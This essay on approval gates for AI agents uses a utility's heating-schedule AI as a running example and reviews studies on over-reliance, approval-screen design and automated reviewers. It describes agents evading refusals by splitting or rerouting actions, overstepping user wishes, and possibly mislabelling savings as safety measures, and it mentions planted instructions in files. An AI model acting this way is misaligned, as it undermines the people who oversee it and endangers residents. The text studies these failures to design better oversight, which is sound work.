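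People can make better decisions overall with AI advice and still become worse at resisting its errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a language model's help. When the model's answer came with a supporting citation, the rate at which physicians adopted correct advice rose from 34% to 77%, but the rate at which they resisted wrong advice fell from 92% to 35%.

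An AI that proposes a heating schedule can cite a study showing that healthy adults tolerate cooler rooms. Even if the study is real and accurately cited, it may not apply to a frail resident. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, states that people defer to an AI more often when its output is harder to check.

One remedy is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which asking people to decide before seeing a recommendation reduced their over-reliance on it. The utility's doctor could read only the schedule, write down the worst harm it might cause, and then open the AI's risk assessment.

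### What the approver should see

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information improves approval decisions. They divided 80 volunteers equally among four versions of an approval screen, and each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

With only a short description of the action, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 33%. The last version contained the same facts as the full log but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect in one place, and people who used it approved 24%. The drop from 33% to 24% could be due to chance, so the evidence that more information helps is stronger than the evidence for any particular layout.

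The better screens took longer to read. A typical decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 with the linked version, and people approved fewer of the legitimate requests (86%, down from 92%). Even with the best screen, they approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of the requests they saw were unsafe, whereas real approvers rarely see a dangerous one and so may well do worse.

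The log's contents came from separate software that recorded what the agent had done, rather than from the agent's own account. The utility should take the same precaution. For the original proposal, reduced to a first trial in 500 homes, the approval page might contain these entries:

- **The change, in plain words.** The thermostat goes down by 1.5 °C from 5 pm to 7 pm on weekdays. A draughty room may stay cooler than usual until about 9 pm.
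- **Who is exposed.** Everyone living in 500 homes. In 90 of these, nobody answered the question about frail residents.
- **The worst plausible harm.** The cold makes a frail person seriously ill, and the utility doesn't find out until after the trial.
- **How it is undone.** A command restores the setting within seconds and the room within about two hours. An engineer tested the command yesterday. Nothing reliably undoes the illness.
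- **Evidence not written by the AI.** A doctor's assessment, the thermostat company's temperature records, and a list of residents' answers that the approver can open.

A doctor who read the second and third entries would probably refuse. The same doctor might approve if the page instead gave the prediction "minor discomfort, 98% of users unaffected", whether or not that figure was true.

As with a frozen candidate, any later change by the AI should require new approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that some software lets the user edit an action before approving it. The doctor could then reduce the cut to 0.5 °C, but an engineer should check that the edited schedule doesn't create a new peak elsewhere.

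A refusal also needs to cover more than one command. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach, and the practitioner could no longer tell whether it was respecting the boundary. Similarly, if a doctor refuses a two-hour heating cut, the AI might propose three 40-minute cuts in a row. The doctor should record the reason for refusing as a limit on the result, such as a minimum bedroom temperature, and separate software should enforce that limit.

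### Who reviews, and how much they can review

An approver needs some independence from the people who gain when a test goes ahead. If the manager responsible for cutting peak demand also approves the heating trials, every refusal worsens that manager's results. A doctor from outside the utility has less reason to say yes. But independence achieves little without authority, as OpenAI's tone specialists found with the sycophantic ChatGPT update. The utility should let the doctor refuse a trial without any product manager being able to overrule the decision, and name a deputy so that nobody lets a trial through because the doctor is on holiday.

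Ethics committees are more independent than most company reviewers, but they work slowly. A committee that meets for three hours once a month and spends 20 minutes on each application can consider nine a month. At 17 hours per study, one copy of the Explore Science system running continuously could produce about 42 studies in a 30-day month, and ten copies could produce about 420. A few more committee members would not close that gap.

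A committee could instead approve a range of studies. The committee that reviewed Explore Science's work in effect did this by allowing only three established instruments. Wehr and colleagues designed the system so that researchers can set limits on its decisions and review its outputs at any stage, although it can also run without their involvement. A committee could make some of these checks compulsory. It might also set a maximum study length, exclude certain groups of people, and read a random sample of the studies each month. Two members could decide urgent questions between meetings.

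Some researchers have no access to an ethics board. Yan reports that the permissions study received no formal ethics review because the research environment didn't provide one. The risk was low, since the participants gave informed consent and the simulated assistant couldn't act on real accounts. But a researcher without such access could also run a much riskier experiment, and a cheap AI system makes that easier.

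### A second AI as the reviewer

The best argument for an AI reviewer is that it doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%, and the check's rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. An AI could also read all 40 heating proposals in full, compare each with every earlier one, and detect that three schedules would cool the same home on six evenings.

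Anthropic shows the reviewer the user's messages and the agent's actions. It withholds the agent's explanations, which might persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. When Anthropic included this material, the reviewer became worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. A human approver might also do better without seeing the AI's arguments for its actions.

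The check uses a quick filter to flag anything suspicious, then a slower one to reconsider only what the first has flagged. The full process wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had overstepped the user's wishes. Because the second sample is so small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a piece of work hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent erase the work's history. An AI reviewer could make the same error by treating a heating customer's agreement to "energy-saving tests" as permission to cut the heating sharply on a freezing night.

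An AI reviewer may also miss the same problems as the proposer, especially if the same company trained both. A second AI with the heating AI's data would also miss that a customer's frail mother had moved in. AI reviewers might also rely too much on other software. *Trusting the Tool* investigates this in models that look for security flaws in code, and tests remedies similar to those that researchers have tried on people.

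Adding human review to an AI check improves safety only if the person stops harmful actions that the AI doesn't. In Anthropic's experiment, the human testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check let through, so adding their decisions would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. In Yan's study, one group used an AI reviewer that referred all seven unwanted actions to the person, and people still approved 46% of them.

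AI reviewers are already in wide use. Anthropic made its check the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. Cursor, which sells a competing coding tool, says its AI review interrupts the user in about 7% of the chats it covers. Both companies benefit when agents run with fewer interruptions, and a low interruption rate doesn't show that the reviewer interrupted at the right moments. Anthropic says its check is not a "drop-in replacement" for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and it still recommends that people review such changes.

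The utility could reasonably let an AI reviewer refuse a proposal or send it to a person, but not approve one outside the agreed range. The utility would lose a schedule if the AI wrongly refused a proposal, but someone could end up in hospital if it wrongly approved one. A named person would also still be accountable for each risky trial.

### What waiting costs

Requiring human approval delays good changes as well as bad ones. Suppose the heating AI discovers that the existing schedule leaves some bedrooms at 15 °C, and that a different one would prevent one hospital admission a week. A three-week review would then result in three avoidable admissions. People make the same argument about drug regulation, where patients may die while an effective treatment awaits approval.

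People harmed by delay are also harder to identify, which gives reviewers a reason to be too cautious. A reviewer who approves a harmful schedule may face an inquiry, but nobody is likely to trace an ordinary winter illness to a proposal that was waiting for review.

Companies more often lose quality. Zhang and colleagues say that even when computing power allows more trials, human attention and engineering time limit the range of ideas a team can explore. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted its automated check submitted about 25% more code changes. Those customers chose to adopt it, so they may already have differed from the others, and more changes don't necessarily make a better product.

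The case for a gate can be written as a comparison of the two harms. For each proposal, the expected number of households the gate protects is

q × c × H − (1 − q) × d × B

where q is the share of proposals that are harmful, c is the share of those that the reviewer catches, and H is the number of households that a harmful proposal would make ill. The delay is d weeks, and B is the number of households that an average harmless proposal would protect each week.

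Suppose 1 proposal in 50 is as dangerous as the original heating cut and would make 100 households ill, while the average harmless proposal would keep 0.05 households a week from falling ill. If the reviewer catches half of the dangerous proposals and takes two weeks, the gate prevents 1 illness per proposal and allows about 0.1 through delay, so it is clearly worth having. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of them, the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, and takes eight weeks, the gate prevents 0.27 illnesses and allows 0.39, so it does more harm than having no gate.

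This is a strong argument against requiring approval for every step, but a weaker one against approval gates in general. Most proposals by AI agents don't save anyone. Few of the ideas that Kuaishou's agents worked on became launchable changes, so making such ideas wait for approval mostly delays ones that nobody would miss. A utility can usually still lower its electricity peak a week later, whereas a resident who becomes ill may not recover.

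Some people would say that making someone ill in an experiment is worse than failing to prevent an illness, particularly if that person never agreed to take part. Others would count the two equally. The gate in the first calculation is justified on either view, but the gate in the second is not justified if the two count equally.

The utility can also shorten the wait for urgent changes. Residents, engineers and the software should all be able to restore normal heating immediately, without approval. A proposal to warm dangerously cold bedrooms can go to the front of the queue, and at 45 minutes per review, a doctor could decide on it the same day. But a person should choose which proposals count as urgent, because an AI that learns from its results could learn to describe every energy saving as a safety measure.
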